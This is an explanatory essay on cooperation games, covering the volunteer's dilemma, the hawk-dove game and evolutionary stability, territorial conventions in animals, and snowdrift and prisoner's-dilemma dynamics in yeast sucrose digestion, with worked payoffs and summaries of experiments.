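The poorer party may have to do the work even when nobody makes a threat. FAO describes a rich farmer and a poor one who depend on the same irrigation canal, which either could maintain alone. The rich farmer has other assets, but the poor one has only a small irrigated plot and would be ruined without water. The assumption that one farmer could maintain the canal is more plausible than it sounds. On the Thambesi irrigation system in Nepal, the work before the monsoon takes only four or five hours if all the farmers take part, so a few of them could do it for everyone.

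Suppose maintenance would cost the poor farmer 4, whether or not anyone helped, and losing the crop would cost him 1,000. He should do the work if he thinks the chance that the rich farmer will neglect it is greater than 1 in 250. Ordinary forgetfulness could make neglect that likely, so the poor farmer maintains the canal for both of them.

An even poorer person may escape this pressure. In another of FAO's examples, two people can each conserve or deplete a shared resource. The poor user needs income now and does better by depleting it, whatever the other does. The rich user therefore conserves alone and gets 13, while the poor one gets 5. Poverty works like the disabled steering wheel, because the rich user knows that the poor one cannot give way.

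The rich user can still recover some of the cost by proposing a rule requiring everyone to take part. In FAO's version, anyone who free-rides on the other's restraint pays the other 3. Both users then conserve, which raises the rich user's payoff from 13 to 15 and lowers the poor user's from 5 to 4. The poor user would vote against the rule. The rule also needs an outsider to collect the fines, since neither user would willingly fine himself.

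By FAO's own figures, the fine restrains the rich user. Once the poor user conserves, the rich one gets 15 by conserving too and could get 17 by running the resource down, but the fine reduces that 17 to 14. The figures therefore don't quite support FAO's view that the rule is a deception because the rich user appears to accept a restriction but was going to conserve anyway.

### The volunteer's dilemma

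The game can also involve a whole village of fishermen, each with 8 to lose. One trip to the capital is enough, but anyone who lobbies makes a separate trip and bears the full cost of 4. This is the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

In a village of *N* fishermen there are *N* equilibria with exactly one lobbyist, and the villagers may have no way to choose among them. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone lobbies with the same probability *p*. A fisherman who lobbies gains *b* − *c* for certain. One who stays at home gains *b* if at least one of the other *N* − 1 lobbies. He is indifferent when:

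b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

(1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b

The left side of the second line is the chance that none of the others lobbies. The chance that nobody at all lobbies is (1 − p)^N, which gives:

Chance that nobody lobbies = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

For the village, *c*/*b* is one half:

| Fishermen in the village | Chance that each one lobbies | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
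| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% |

When each fisherman who lobbies pays the full cost, two fishermen fail to get protection a quarter of the time, compared with one time in nine when those who lobby split it. Adding more fishermen makes failure more likely, even though more people could help. Each fisherman must be indifferent between lobbying and staying home, which requires the chance that none of the others lobbies to be one half, whether there is one other fisherman or ninety-nine. The village then fails only if he stays home too, which he nearly always does in a large village.

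In this equilibrium every fisherman can expect to gain 4 by playing at random. As Diekmann pointed out, that is the same as the gain from the cautious choice, which is to do the lobbying himself. The fisherman therefore gets no benefit from having neighbours who might do it for him. If a village of ten drew lots to choose one lobbyist, the average gain would be 7.6. Diekmann concluded that there is a definite answer to what is rational only when players can communicate freely.

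He connected the game with *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from work by psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané. In a 1968 experiment, they staged a seizure and found that people were less likely to report it when more bystanders were around. But each group contained only one real subject, as Kopányi-Peuker (2018) notes in *Yes, I'll do it*, so the experiment could not show whether a victim in a larger group was less likely to get any help.

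Commitment also becomes riskier in a group. In Taylor's example, most members of a committee support a proposal but would rather not attend the vote. Each supporter wants to be among the first to find a convincing excuse. If too many find one, the proposal fails.

Growth can also turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. FAO considers a job whose total cost rises with the size of the group while each member's benefit stays the same. Suppose that lobbying for *N* fishermen costs 2 + *N*, split among those who lobby, and that protection is worth 8 to each fisherman. In a village of five, a fisherman would lobby alone if nobody else did, since it would cost him 7. In a village of seven, it would cost him 9, so he would refuse. Defection is then dominant, although each fisherman would pay only about 1.3 if everyone lobbied.

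Olson made a similar argument against large groups. Taylor replies that a group's size is a poor guide to whether it is privileged, because even a large group may include someone who would gain by paying the whole cost alone.

### A test with online workers

The volunteer's dilemma predicts that as a group grows, each member becomes less likely to volunteer and the group becomes less likely to have even one volunteer. Experiments support the prediction about individuals but usually not the one about groups, according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025).

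Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once for a benefit of 10 euros. When volunteering cost 5 euros, 31 per cent of people in groups of three volunteered and two thirds of those groups had a volunteer, almost exactly as predicted. But in a group of about 100, where the equilibrium rate is below 1 per cent, 21 per cent volunteered. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer.

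In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) tested the game with more than 2,000 people they hired through a German online labour market to rate forum comments for hate speech. After each worker had rated 30 comments, the researchers asked for one volunteer per team to rate 30 more. If anyone on the team volunteered, every member received a 90-cent bonus. The teams had 3, 30 or 300 members, and workers did not know what their teammates had chosen.

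Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered at every team size, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A second experiment with 2,733 people on the same platform gave nearly the same rates. Afterwards, 93 per cent of the workers could recall the size of their team, so they had not overlooked it.

The researchers also ran two control conditions in which each worker's pay depended only on that worker's choice. When the second batch paid 90 cents, 68 per cent agreed to do it. When it paid nothing, 27 per cent agreed. The task therefore seems to have been worth doing without pay for roughly a quarter of the workers, so they were not in a volunteer's dilemma. That leaves about another quarter who volunteered even in teams of 300, giving up around fifteen minutes for a bonus they were practically certain to get anyway.

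They may not have realised how certain it was that somebody else would volunteer. Workers in teams of 300 put the chance at 71 per cent on average, when it was virtually 100 per cent. But workers who were more confident that somebody else would volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what we would expect if they cared only about money and time. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people do not want to seem selfish when they think others are helping. Alternatively, people who had decided to volunteer may have assumed that others would do the same.

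Another of their explanations is that the workers cared about the purpose of the task. In a follow-up with 338 people, the researchers told some that the extra ratings would help with research and others that nobody would use them. Among those who thought the ratings were useless, 72 per cent volunteered in teams of 3 and 55 per cent in teams of 30. Among those who thought them useful, the rates were 73 and 64 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few people, chance could also explain why the drop was larger among those who thought the ratings useless, so the follow-up is only weak evidence that a sense of purpose stops people from responding to team size.

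An employer who only needs the job done can rely on a large team of such workers, but they waste much of their effort. In a team of 300, more than 150 people volunteered for a job that needed one. If the fishermen behaved this way, the trawlers would stay out, but half the village would travel to the capital to make the same request.

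## Animals contesting a resource: the hawk-dove game

Animals often settle disputes over mates and territory without serious injury. In many snake species, rival males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes his side. The Arabian oryx has horns that point so far backwards that two males have to kneel to fight. Males who win such contests tend to leave more offspring, so Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* why natural selection had not produced more effective fighters.

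The accepted explanation for restraint in animal fights was that unrestrained fighting would injure many animals and so endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price thought this inadequate because selection between groups is likely to be effective only in special circumstances. They reasoned that if restraint is common, it should benefit the individual animal that shows it, and they used game theory to find out whether it could.

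### Hawks and doves

Biologists usually explain the idea with the hawk-dove game, although the 1973 article contained a more complicated model (Leimar and McNamara, 2023, *Game theory in biology*). In the simple game, two animals contest a resource worth *V*, and a serious injury lowers an animal's payoff by *C*. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A dove only displays, and retreats if the other animal attacks.

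Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining *V* or losing *C*, so each averages (*V* − *C*)/2. A hawk takes the whole resource from a dove, which leaves unharmed with nothing. Two doves average *V*/2 each, because they either share the resource or win it equally often. With *V* at 50 and *C* at 100, the payoffs are:

| | The other plays dove | The other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove (cooperate)** | R = V/2 = 25 | S = 0 |
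| **Hawk (defect)** | T = V = 50 | P = (V − C)/2 = −25 |

These payoffs are in the snowdrift order, T > R > S > P. Adding 25 to each and multiplying by four gives the drivers' payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, so with these numbers the two games are equivalent.

Unlike a driver who clears the road, though, a dove produces nothing. The food or territory is there whatever the animals do, and cooperating means giving way. A dove contributes by preventing a fight. A pair gets −50 in total with no doves and 50 with one or two, so a second dove, like a second shovel, adds nothing to the total.

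If half the population plays hawk, a hawk averages 12.5 (half of −25 plus half of 50), and so does a dove (half of 0 plus half of 25). Neither type has an advantage, so the population stays at this mixture. In a population of only doves, every animal would average 25. The difference comes from the quarter of contests in which two hawks meet. In general, the share of hawks in the stable mixture is *V*/*C*.

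Raising *V* above *C* turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the resource is worth 150 and an injury still subtracts 100, two hawks average 25 each, and a dove that meets a hawk still gets 0. Playing hawk is now dominant, so every contest is a fight and every animal averages 25, whereas they would average 75 if they all played dove.

Some animals do fight to the death. Leimar and McNamara expect this when an animal will probably never breed unless it wins now, because it then has little to lose by risking its life. Only one newly emerged honeybee queen can inherit a colony, and rival queens kill each other even though they are probably related. Male fig wasps injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge in each fig.

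### Why a mixture can last

Maynard Smith and Price replaced the reasoning player with a test of what natural selection would leave in place. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly all of a population uses it, no rare alternative leaves more offspring. To put this exactly, let E(A, B) be the payoff to strategy A against strategy B. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

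- E(I, I) > E(J, I)
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

The first condition means that a rare J does worse than the majority. The second applies when a rare J does equally well. J could then spread by chance until its users began to meet each other, so strategy I must do better than J in contests against J.

Doves fail the test because a hawk among them gets 50 while they get 25, and hawks fail it because a dove among them gets 0 while they average −25. Playing hawk half the time passes the test. Every strategy earns 12.5 against an opponent who does this, so stability depends on the second condition. Against a mutant that plays hawk with probability *m*, playing hawk half the time earns 50(½ − *m*)² more than the mutant earns against its own kind, which is positive for every *m* except one half.

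A population of lifelong hawks and lifelong doves returns to the same mixture. If hawks make up a share *s* of the population, a hawk averages 25 − 50*s* more than a dove. At 40 per cent hawks, hawks average 20 and doves 15, so hawks increase. At 60 per cent, hawks average 5 and doves 10, so hawks decline. Each type does better when it is below its equilibrium share, which here is one half, so the rarer type increases. If *V* were 90, hawks would still increase at 80 per cent of the population. Because the population returns to the mixture after a disturbance, the mixture is more stable there than between two drivers.

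A population of fixed hawks and doves has the same number of fights and the same average payoffs as one whose members randomise. An observer can tell the two apart only by watching the same animals in several contests. The difference matters if animals can recognise each other, because the best reply to a known hawk is to retreat, so the hawk wins without fighting. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that some animals fake uncontrollable rage for this reason, but that selection would then favour opponents who called the bluff. A signal that no animal could fake would be more useful, like the driver's disabled steering wheel. Their possible example is musth, a periodic state in which male elephants secrete a dark fluid from glands on the face and become so dangerous that other elephants avoid them.

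The table also assumes that two doves settle their contest without loss. Maynard Smith and Price considered contests in which neither animal can injure the other, so the one that persists longer wins, and the time spent reduces both animals' payoffs. No fixed limit on persistence is stable, because a mutant that held out slightly longer would win every time. The stable strategy is to choose a limit at random, accepting a loss of *x* with probability density (1/*V*)e^(−*x*/*V*). On average, the two animals' combined losses then equal the value of the resource. If doves settled their contests like this, each would average 0 instead of 25, and the equilibrium share of hawks would rise from one half to two thirds.

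### Animals that retaliate

Maynard Smith and Price themselves explained restraint through retaliation. In their computer model, animals took turns choosing to make a conventional move, make a dangerous move or retreat. Each dangerous move had a one-in-ten chance of seriously injuring the opponent. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury, with smaller losses for scratches and smaller gains for saving time.

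They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. A *mouse* never makes a dangerous move and flees from one. A *hawk* makes nothing else. A *retaliator* fights conventionally unless the opponent makes a dangerous move, and then replies in kind. A *prober-retaliator* does the same but occasionally tries a dangerous move, and keeps going if the opponent doesn't hit back. The average payoffs for these four were:

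| | Against a mouse | Against a hawk | Against a retaliator | Against a prober-retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mouse** | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| **Hawk** | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| **Retaliator** | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| **Prober-retaliator** | 56.7 | −20.1 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

Hawks do very well against mice but very badly against animals that retaliate. A population of retaliators therefore keeps hawks out, and its members rarely hurt each other. This showed that restraint can benefit the individual.

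Maynard Smith and Price called the retaliator evolutionarily stable, but their numbers don't quite meet their own definition. A mouse and a retaliator each score 29 against retaliators, and they also score the same against mice. Mice can therefore spread by chance. Once mice exceed 7 per cent of the population, prober-retaliators do better than retaliators by exploiting the mice. Leimar and McNamara note that other researchers soon questioned the result.

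They also suggest that the idea came from Cold War theories of deterrence, which Price knew well. In their view, later work has shown that how much an animal would lose by dying matters more than the threat of retaliation. In many contests, rivals can also find out who is stronger before anyone gets hurt. Red deer stags roar at each other and walk side by side before they lock antlers, and a stag that is clearly weaker can leave at either stage.

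### Owners, intruders and the reverse rule

So far the two animals have been in identical positions, but often one already holds the territory and the other has just arrived. If both can tell which is which, an animal can follow a third strategy, called *bourgeois*, in which it plays hawk when it owns the territory and dove when it is the intruder.

Suppose that each animal is the owner in half its contests and that ownership affects neither its strength nor the value of the territory. Formulas from the University of Maryland then give these averages for *V* = 50 and *C* = 100:

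| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −25 | 50 | 12.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |
| **Bourgeois** | −12.5 | 37.5 | 25 |

In a bourgeois population, no animals fight and each averages 25. A hawk or dove mutant averages only 12.5, so natural selection maintains the bourgeois strategy. Ownership settles each contest, as the coin toss did for the fishermen.

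The old mixture is no longer stable once animals can see their roles. A bourgeois mutant does as well as everyone else while it is rare, and when it meets another bourgeois it averages 25, compared with 12.5 for an animal that ignores ownership. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011) prove that an evolutionarily stable strategy never involves random choice if both players recognise a difference between their roles, even one unrelated to strength.

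The argument does not depend on the owner winning. If every owner gave way and every intruder fought, the animals would again average 25 without any fights. A bourgeois mutant among them would average 0, because it would fight whenever it was the owner and give way needlessly whenever it was the intruder. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, found that contests with known roles almost always have two stable outcomes, with a different role winning in each.

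Yet the reverse rule is extremely rare. In *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (2006), Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell knew of reports from only two species, the social spider *Oecobius civitas* and captive goldeye fish. The spider's behaviour may have another explanation. Kokko and colleagues refer readers to *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998), which argues that apparently paradoxical behaviour can make sense once we know which game the animal is playing.

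One objection to the reverse rule is that nobody would keep a territory long enough to breed, since every newcomer would soon lose it to the next. The simple table leaves this out because it treats *V* and *C* as constants. In a model by Kokko and colleagues, both depend on how the whole population behaves. Owners breed, and animals without a territory either wait for an owner to die or challenge one, at the risk of dying in the fight. When fights are common, many animals without a territory die, so the survivors have less competition for vacancies and less reason to fight. Owners then face fewer challengers, so a territory is more valuable and they have more reason to defend it.

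The researchers ran the model with 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and encounter rates, each starting from a population in which every animal fought. Full or partial respect for owners evolved in 592 runs, fighting continued in 398, and the reverse rule evolved in ten. In those ten, owners' underlying death rate was on average 44 times that of animals without a territory.

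In the model, the reverse rule, under which owners yield to intruders, is stable wherever respect for owners is stable. But the model explains why evolution would seldom produce it, provided that the ancestors of territorial animals fought over everything.

### Do animals use ownership as an arbitrary rule?

The best-known evidence comes from the speckled wood butterfly. In the summer of 1976, the biologist Nick Davies watched males in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, defend patches of sunlight on the forest floor, where they waited for females. When another male arrived, the two spiralled upwards for a few seconds and the intruder left. Davies described the study to Sridhar (2018) in *Revisiting Davies 1978*. Davies netted an owner, let another male settle in the sunspot and then released the first. The newcomer won every time, even if he had been there for only a minute or two. In five cases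 Davies slipped a second male into an occupied sunspot unnoticed, and when the two met, they fought much more intensely.

This looked like the bourgeois strategy, including the case where both animals think they are the owner. Later studies did not support this interpretation. Leimar and McNamara cite field observations in which an owner who had left for a while usually won his sunspot back, and a cage experiment in which males persisted longer if they had recently met females near the territory. Kemp and Wiklund, in *Residency effects in animal contests*, concluded that these butterflies do not use residency as an arbitrary cue. Their experiments suggested that naturally more aggressive males accumulate as residents. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* also found a difference between individuals, with more active males more likely to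 win.

Davies now thinks that he accepted the arbitrary rule too quickly. Sunspots were plentiful that summer and most males got one eventually, so he suspects that a sunspot was never worth a serious fight. *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly* (Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues, 2007) found that residents mated about twice as often as other males, so a sunspot is certainly valuable. But if an intruder expects to find an empty sunspot soon, winning an occupied one gains him only a little extra time. That would explain why the contests were short, but not why the newcomer won all of them.

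Krebs, in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed resident pairs and released them after others had moved in. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to defeat the former residents. Under a purely arbitrary rule, the extra time would make no difference, but birds have more reason to fight for a territory as they get to know it.

Respect for owners can still be very strong. In *Bourgeois behavior and freeloading in the colonial orb web spider Parawixia bistriata*, 93 per cent of intruders left without a fight after the owner bounced on its web. But intruders would also leave if owners were stronger or valued the site more, and Leimar and McNamara consider this the likely explanation for most species.

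Kokko and colleagues reply that a real advantage for owners does not rule out a convention, since the advantage may only strengthen a rule that would exist without it. They add that researchers who record only fights will miss the clearest cases of respect for ownership. A study of cichlid fish, for example, left out the 95 per cent of encounters in which the intruder retreated. This is a good reason to count retreats as well as fights, but not direct evidence that any species follows an arbitrary rule.

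### People in one group or two

Separate groups can come to play different roles even if no animal knows the roles exist. Suppose northern animals only ever meet southern ones, so the advantage of playing hawk in the north depends on the share of hawks in the south. Suppose also that 60 per cent of southerners play hawk, enough that northerners do better as doves. As northern hawks become rarer, southerners gain even more by playing hawk. The groups diverge until one consists entirely of hawks and the other entirely of doves. In a single population, by contrast, an increase in hawks reduces the hawks' own advantage.

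The economists Ryan Oprea, Keith Henwood and Daniel Friedman tested this in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*. They ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with ten. *V* was 12 and *C* was 18, and they added 3 to every payoff, so two hawks got nothing, two doves got 9 each, and a hawk facing a dove got 15 while the dove got 3. Each session had 20 periods of two minutes. The students could switch between the two choices, labelled A and B, at any time, and a screen showed their earnings and their opponents' average choice.

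For ten periods, each student played against everyone else in the session. For the other ten, the computer split the students into two groups and matched each student only with those in the other group. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but the students never knew which one was in use.

| | One group, predicted | One group, observed | Two groups, predicted | Two groups, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
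| Students playing hawk | 67% | about 67% | 50% | about halfway from 67% to 50% |
| Gap in hawk play between the two halves of the session | 21 points, by chance | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

The observed figures for the gap and the earnings are estimates for the end of a period. With one group, play reached the predicted mixture within seconds, but two groups were still diverging when the period ended.

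The separation is striking because the payoffs were so unequal. Complete separation gives one group 15 and the other 3, when everyone could have had 9. Members of the losing group had an obvious reason to resist, but a student who played hawk against a group of hawks would get nothing instead of 3. By the end, only one or two students in the more dovish group were still playing hawk.

Chance and history both influenced which group won. The computer picked everyone's first choice at random in each period. If these choices clearly favoured the group that had ended the previous period as the hawks, that group won again about 90 per cent of the time. If they clearly favoured the other group, the two groups were about equally likely to win.

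The students' play also provides some evidence of fixed types. In the one-group periods, the mix of hawk and dove seems to have come largely from students who stuck to one strategy, about twice as many to hawk as to dove, and less from students who each played hawk two thirds of the time.

Slower experiments produced much less separation. In an earlier study by Friedman, people made 10 to 16 simultaneous choices in each game. With two groups, play stayed near the mixed equilibrium in 81 per cent of cases and came within one player of complete separation in only 14 per cent. People seem to need many chances to adjust before separate groups settle into opposite roles.

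## Yeast cells sharing sugar: one organism, both games

Researchers can control a game more closely with baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, than with students or butterflies. They can delete the gene behind an action that burdens the cell, mix cells with and without the gene in any proportion, and count the descendants a few days later. They can also change the payoffs by changing the flask's contents. They have found both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game in this one species.

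### How yeast digests sucrose

Yeast grows best on the simple sugars glucose and fructose. Sucrose, or table sugar, is one molecule of each joined together. Most strains use the gene *SUC2* to make an enzyme called invertase, which they release between the cell's membrane and its outer wall to split sucrose. About 99 per cent of the resulting sugar drifts away before the cell can take it in, and any cell nearby can use it.

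Making invertase slows a cell's growth. In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) measured this effect by growing producers together with otherwise identical cells that lacked *SUC2*. The cells had a little glucose but no sucrose, so the producers made the enzyme but had no sucrose for it to split. The non-producers had a 4 per cent advantage. When each strain grew alone on sucrose, however, the producers grew about 20 per cent faster.

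Producers therefore do better as a group, but a single cell could save resources by living on its neighbours' sugar. In 2004, Duncan Greig and Michael Travisano interpreted this as a prisoner's dilemma. They found that non-producers did worse than producers in sparse cultures but better in dense ones, where they could reach more of their neighbours' sugar.

That evidence fit both games, because in both a defector does better than the cooperators around it. The games differ only in how a cooperator fares among defectors, so telling them apart required testing how a few producers do in a culture of non-producers.

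### Testing each type when it is rare

Adding a few cells of each type to a culture of the other gives the ranking of payoffs that field researchers often can't obtain. If rare non-producers increase among producers, T is higher than R. If rare producers increase among non-producers, S is higher than P. There are four possible results:

| Rare producers | Rare non-producers | What remains in the long run | Game |
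|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | Increase | Only non-producers | Prisoner's dilemma, if producers grow better as a group |
| Increase | Increase | Both types | Snowdrift |
| Increase | Decrease | Only producers | Mutual benefit |
| Decrease | Decrease | Whichever type was common at the start | Coordination game |

Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden ran this test in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast* (2009). They grew a producer strain and a non-producer strain together in sucrose, shook the cultures to spread the sugar evenly, and moved a small sample to fresh medium every day. They could also increase the disadvantage of cooperating by limiting the histidine in the medium. All yeast needs this amino acid, but only the non-producers could make it, so a shortage slowed the producers' growth.

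Each strain increased when it was rare, and cultures that started with very different proportions settled at the same mixture. Gore says in MIT News' *The games microbes play* that the starting point makes no difference. This is the snowdrift result, and the mixture is stable for the same reason as one of hawks and doves. When the researchers raised the cost, fewer producers remained.

### How one per cent of the sugar can be enough

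It is surprising that producers survive at all when they give away 99 per cent of what they make. Gore and colleagues explained it with a short model. Let *f* be the share of producers in the culture and ε the share of its own sugar that a producer keeps. Each producer makes one unit of sugar, keeps ε, and releases the rest into a pool that everyone shares equally. The growth of each type is:

Producer: [ε + f(1 − ε)]^α − c

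Non-producer: [f(1 − ε)]^α

The exponent α describes how growth depends on sugar. If α is 1, doubling the sugar doubles the growth. For yeast, α is about 0.15, so doubling the sugar raises growth by only 11 per cent. A little extra sugar therefore helps a starving cell far more than a well-fed one.

A lone producer among non-producers keeps one hundredth of a unit of sugar. With α at 0.15, its growth benefit is 0.01^0.15, or 0.50, half of what it would get in a culture full of producers. The table shows the four extreme cases with a cost of 0.10, first for yeast and then for an imaginary organism whose growth is proportional to its sugar.

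| | Among producers | Among non-producers |
|---|---|---|
| **Producer, α = 0.15** | R = 0.90 | S = 0.40 |
| **Non-producer, α = 0.15** | T = 0.998 | P = 0 |
| **Producer, α = 1** | R = 0.90 | S = −0.09 |
| **Non-producer, α = 1** | T = 0.99 | P = 0 |

The first pair of rows is a snowdrift game and the second is a prisoner's dilemma, although the cost and the share kept are the same in both. Diminishing returns explain the difference. The road in the snow is an extreme example of them, since a second shoveller adds nothing.

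Producers can invade when *c* is below ε^α, and non-producers can invade when *c* is above 1 − (1 − ε)^α. With ε at 0.01 and α at 0.15, both can invade at any cost between about 0.0015 and 0.50, so the game is a snowdrift game in that range. Below that range producers take over completely, and above it, up to a cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

When α is 1, there is no such range. Subtracting the non-producer's formula from the producer's gives ε − *c*, whatever the value of *f*. Producers take over if the cost is below 0.01 and die out if it is above, because the advantage of defecting is constant, as it was for Rose. Allen and Nowak (2013), in *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, note that the coexistence in yeast fits the theory of both snowdrift games and larger group games in which benefits are not proportional to contributions.

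The four payoffs show that both types will remain but not how many of each. Put into the general formula for the drivers' mixed equilibrium, the yeast payoffs above would give 80 per cent producers. That formula assumes that payoffs change in a straight line as producers become more common. In the yeast model, the first few producers improve everyone's growth so much that the equilibrium is at about 0.3 per cent. At lower costs more producers remain:

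| Cost of making invertase | Producers at equilibrium | Growth at equilibrium | Growth if all were producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 72% | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| 0.005 | 24% | 0.81 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.3% | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Real cultures contain more producers than the model predicts. MacLean and colleagues measured a cost of about 4 per cent. At that cost, the model would leave fewer than 2 per cent producers, but they estimated an equilibrium of 38 to 46 per cent on their agar plates. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sanchez and Gore, 2013) reports about 9 per cent in shaken liquid.

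One likely reason for the higher share of producers in liquid is that the model has no daily cycle. After each dilution there are few cells and almost no free glucose, so producers grow faster because they keep a little of the glucose they make. Non-producers grow faster only once free glucose has built up. The model explains well why both types can persist but is poor at predicting their numbers.

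### Turning one game into the other with glucose

Gore and colleagues also added glucose to the medium. The share of producers fell, and with enough glucose they died out, so the game had become a prisoner's dilemma.

Diminishing returns explain this too. If the medium already gives every cell a tenth of the sugar that a full population of producers would supply, a non-producer among non-producers gets a benefit of 0.1^0.15, or 0.708, instead of nothing. A lone producer has 0.11 units of sugar instead of 0.10, for a benefit of 0.718 before costs. The one per cent it keeps for itself therefore adds only 0.01, compared with half the maximum benefit when the medium supplied no sugar. If the cost is 0.10, T, R, P and S become 1.01, 0.91, 0.71 and 0.62, the order of the prisoner's dilemma.

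The glucose helps all the cells, but it helps the non-producers most because they had nothing. For the drivers, the equivalent would be a bus that takes stranded people most of the way home. Neither driver would then dig alone, although both might still be better off sharing the work.

Gore's curve is an assumption fitted to growth measurements, so it is useful to calculate the payoffs another way. Zomorrodi and Segrè (2017), in *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies*, calculated them from a computer model of yeast's whole network of chemical reactions. They varied the burden of making invertase and the share of sugar that producers keep. A high burden or a low share gave the prisoner's dilemma, a low burden with a high share gave mutual benefit, and intermediate values gave the snowdrift game. Adding glucose turned the entire snowdrift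 region and part of the mutual-benefit region into a prisoner's dilemma.

Ordinary yeast varies its invertase production with the glucose around it. Plentiful glucose switches off the invertase gene, *SUC2*, while a small amount switches it on more strongly than none. As Gore pointed out in the 2010 conference abstract *Games microbes play*, these cells therefore produce invertase when they are among non-producers and stop when other cells are already supplying glucose. This is the best reply in the snowdrift game. A cell can follow this rule with no information about its neighbours except the sugar around it.

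### When a few non-producers help the group

In all the games so far with the drivers' payoffs, a population did best if everyone cooperated. MacLean and colleagues tested whether this was true of yeast. They spread yeast on agar plates with 2 per cent sucrose, varied the share of producers from none to all, and counted the cells once the sugar had run out. The final population was largest when both producers and non-producers were present.

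The standard snowdrift game cannot produce this result. If a share *x* of a population cooperates and individuals meet at random, the average payoff is:

x²R + x(1 − x)(S + T) + (1 − x)²P

With P at 0, a mixture gives the highest average only if S + T is greater than 2R. For the drivers the two are equal, so the average keeps rising until everyone digs. Making joint work even slightly less efficient would make S + T greater than 2R. In the earlier case, two shovellers get in each other's way and each ends up with 150 instead of 200. The average for a population of such drivers is highest, at 160, when 80 per cent of them dig, compared with 150 when they all dig.

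MacLean and colleagues traced the yeast result to two assumptions in the drivers' table that are false for yeast. One is that the benefit is fixed. Getting home is worth 300 to a driver however quickly the road opens, but yeast converts sugar into new cells less efficiently when sugar is abundant. If every cell is a producer, the sucrose breaks down quickly and the cells use the glucose fast and wastefully. In their computer model, making a fifth of the cells non-producers lowered the peak glucose level and made the glucose last longer, so the same amount of sucrose produced more growth.

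The other false assumption is that there is a fixed amount of work to do, as there is for two drivers who stop shovelling when the road is clear. Yeast adjusts its production of invertase to the amount of glucose, which is scarce both when there is sucrose to split and when the sucrose has run out. The cells therefore keep making the enzyme after the sucrose is gone, which MacLean and colleagues compare to "shoveling snow after the path is cleared". Responding to glucose works well for adjusting to what neighbouring cells produce, but it wastes effort once there is no sucrose left. More producers then waste more effort, and R falls.

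In their model, the advantage of a mixture also depended on cells having unequal access to sugar, as they do on a plate. Removing any one of the three conditions restored the usual result, in which a population of producers grows best. They could test two of these predictions. The mixture's advantage disappeared at 0.01 per cent sucrose, where yeast uses sugar efficiently anyway, and in well-shaken flasks. They had no practical way to make yeast match its invertase production to the sucrose, so the evidence for the effect of wasted enzyme comes only from the model.

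Diminishing returns alone could produce the same effect if the cost of making invertase were high enough. In Gore's formula every producer bears the full cost, like the villagers who each made a separate trip to the capital. When nearly all cells are producers, one more adds about 0.15 to the group's growth at a cost of *c*, so the group does best with some non-producers whenever *c* is above roughly 0.15. At a cost of 0.20, the best share of producers is 71 per cent. The 4 per cent cost that MacLean and colleagues measured is far too low for this, which is a reason to take their more detailed explanation seriously.

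The share of producers at which the two types grow equally well differed from the share that gave the largest population, so natural selection doesn't necessarily lead to the best mixture. In their model, the equilibrium mixture still produced more cells than producers alone would, so the group was better off with some defectors than with none.

### The same size, but less able to survive

Counting cells can also fail to reveal harm to a population. Sanchez and Gore grew yeast in shaken sucrose cultures and diluted them 667-fold every day. At equilibrium, with 9 per cent producers, the population was only about 3 per cent smaller than one made up entirely of producers, and measurement error could account for that difference.

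They then diluted both kinds of culture 32,000-fold on a single day. All six cultures of producers recovered, and all six mixed cultures died out. Yeast in sucrose needs a minimum number of producers to build up enough glucose for fast growth. A full culture with 9 per cent producers is well above that minimum on a normal day, but the researchers estimated that the mixed cultures could withstand a shock only about a fifth as large as the cultures of producers could.

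The speed at which dilution increased also affected survival. When Sanchez and Gore raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step, only one of six mixed cultures survived. When they paused at 1,333-fold for ten days on the way, all six survived. Cultures containing only producers survived both treatments.

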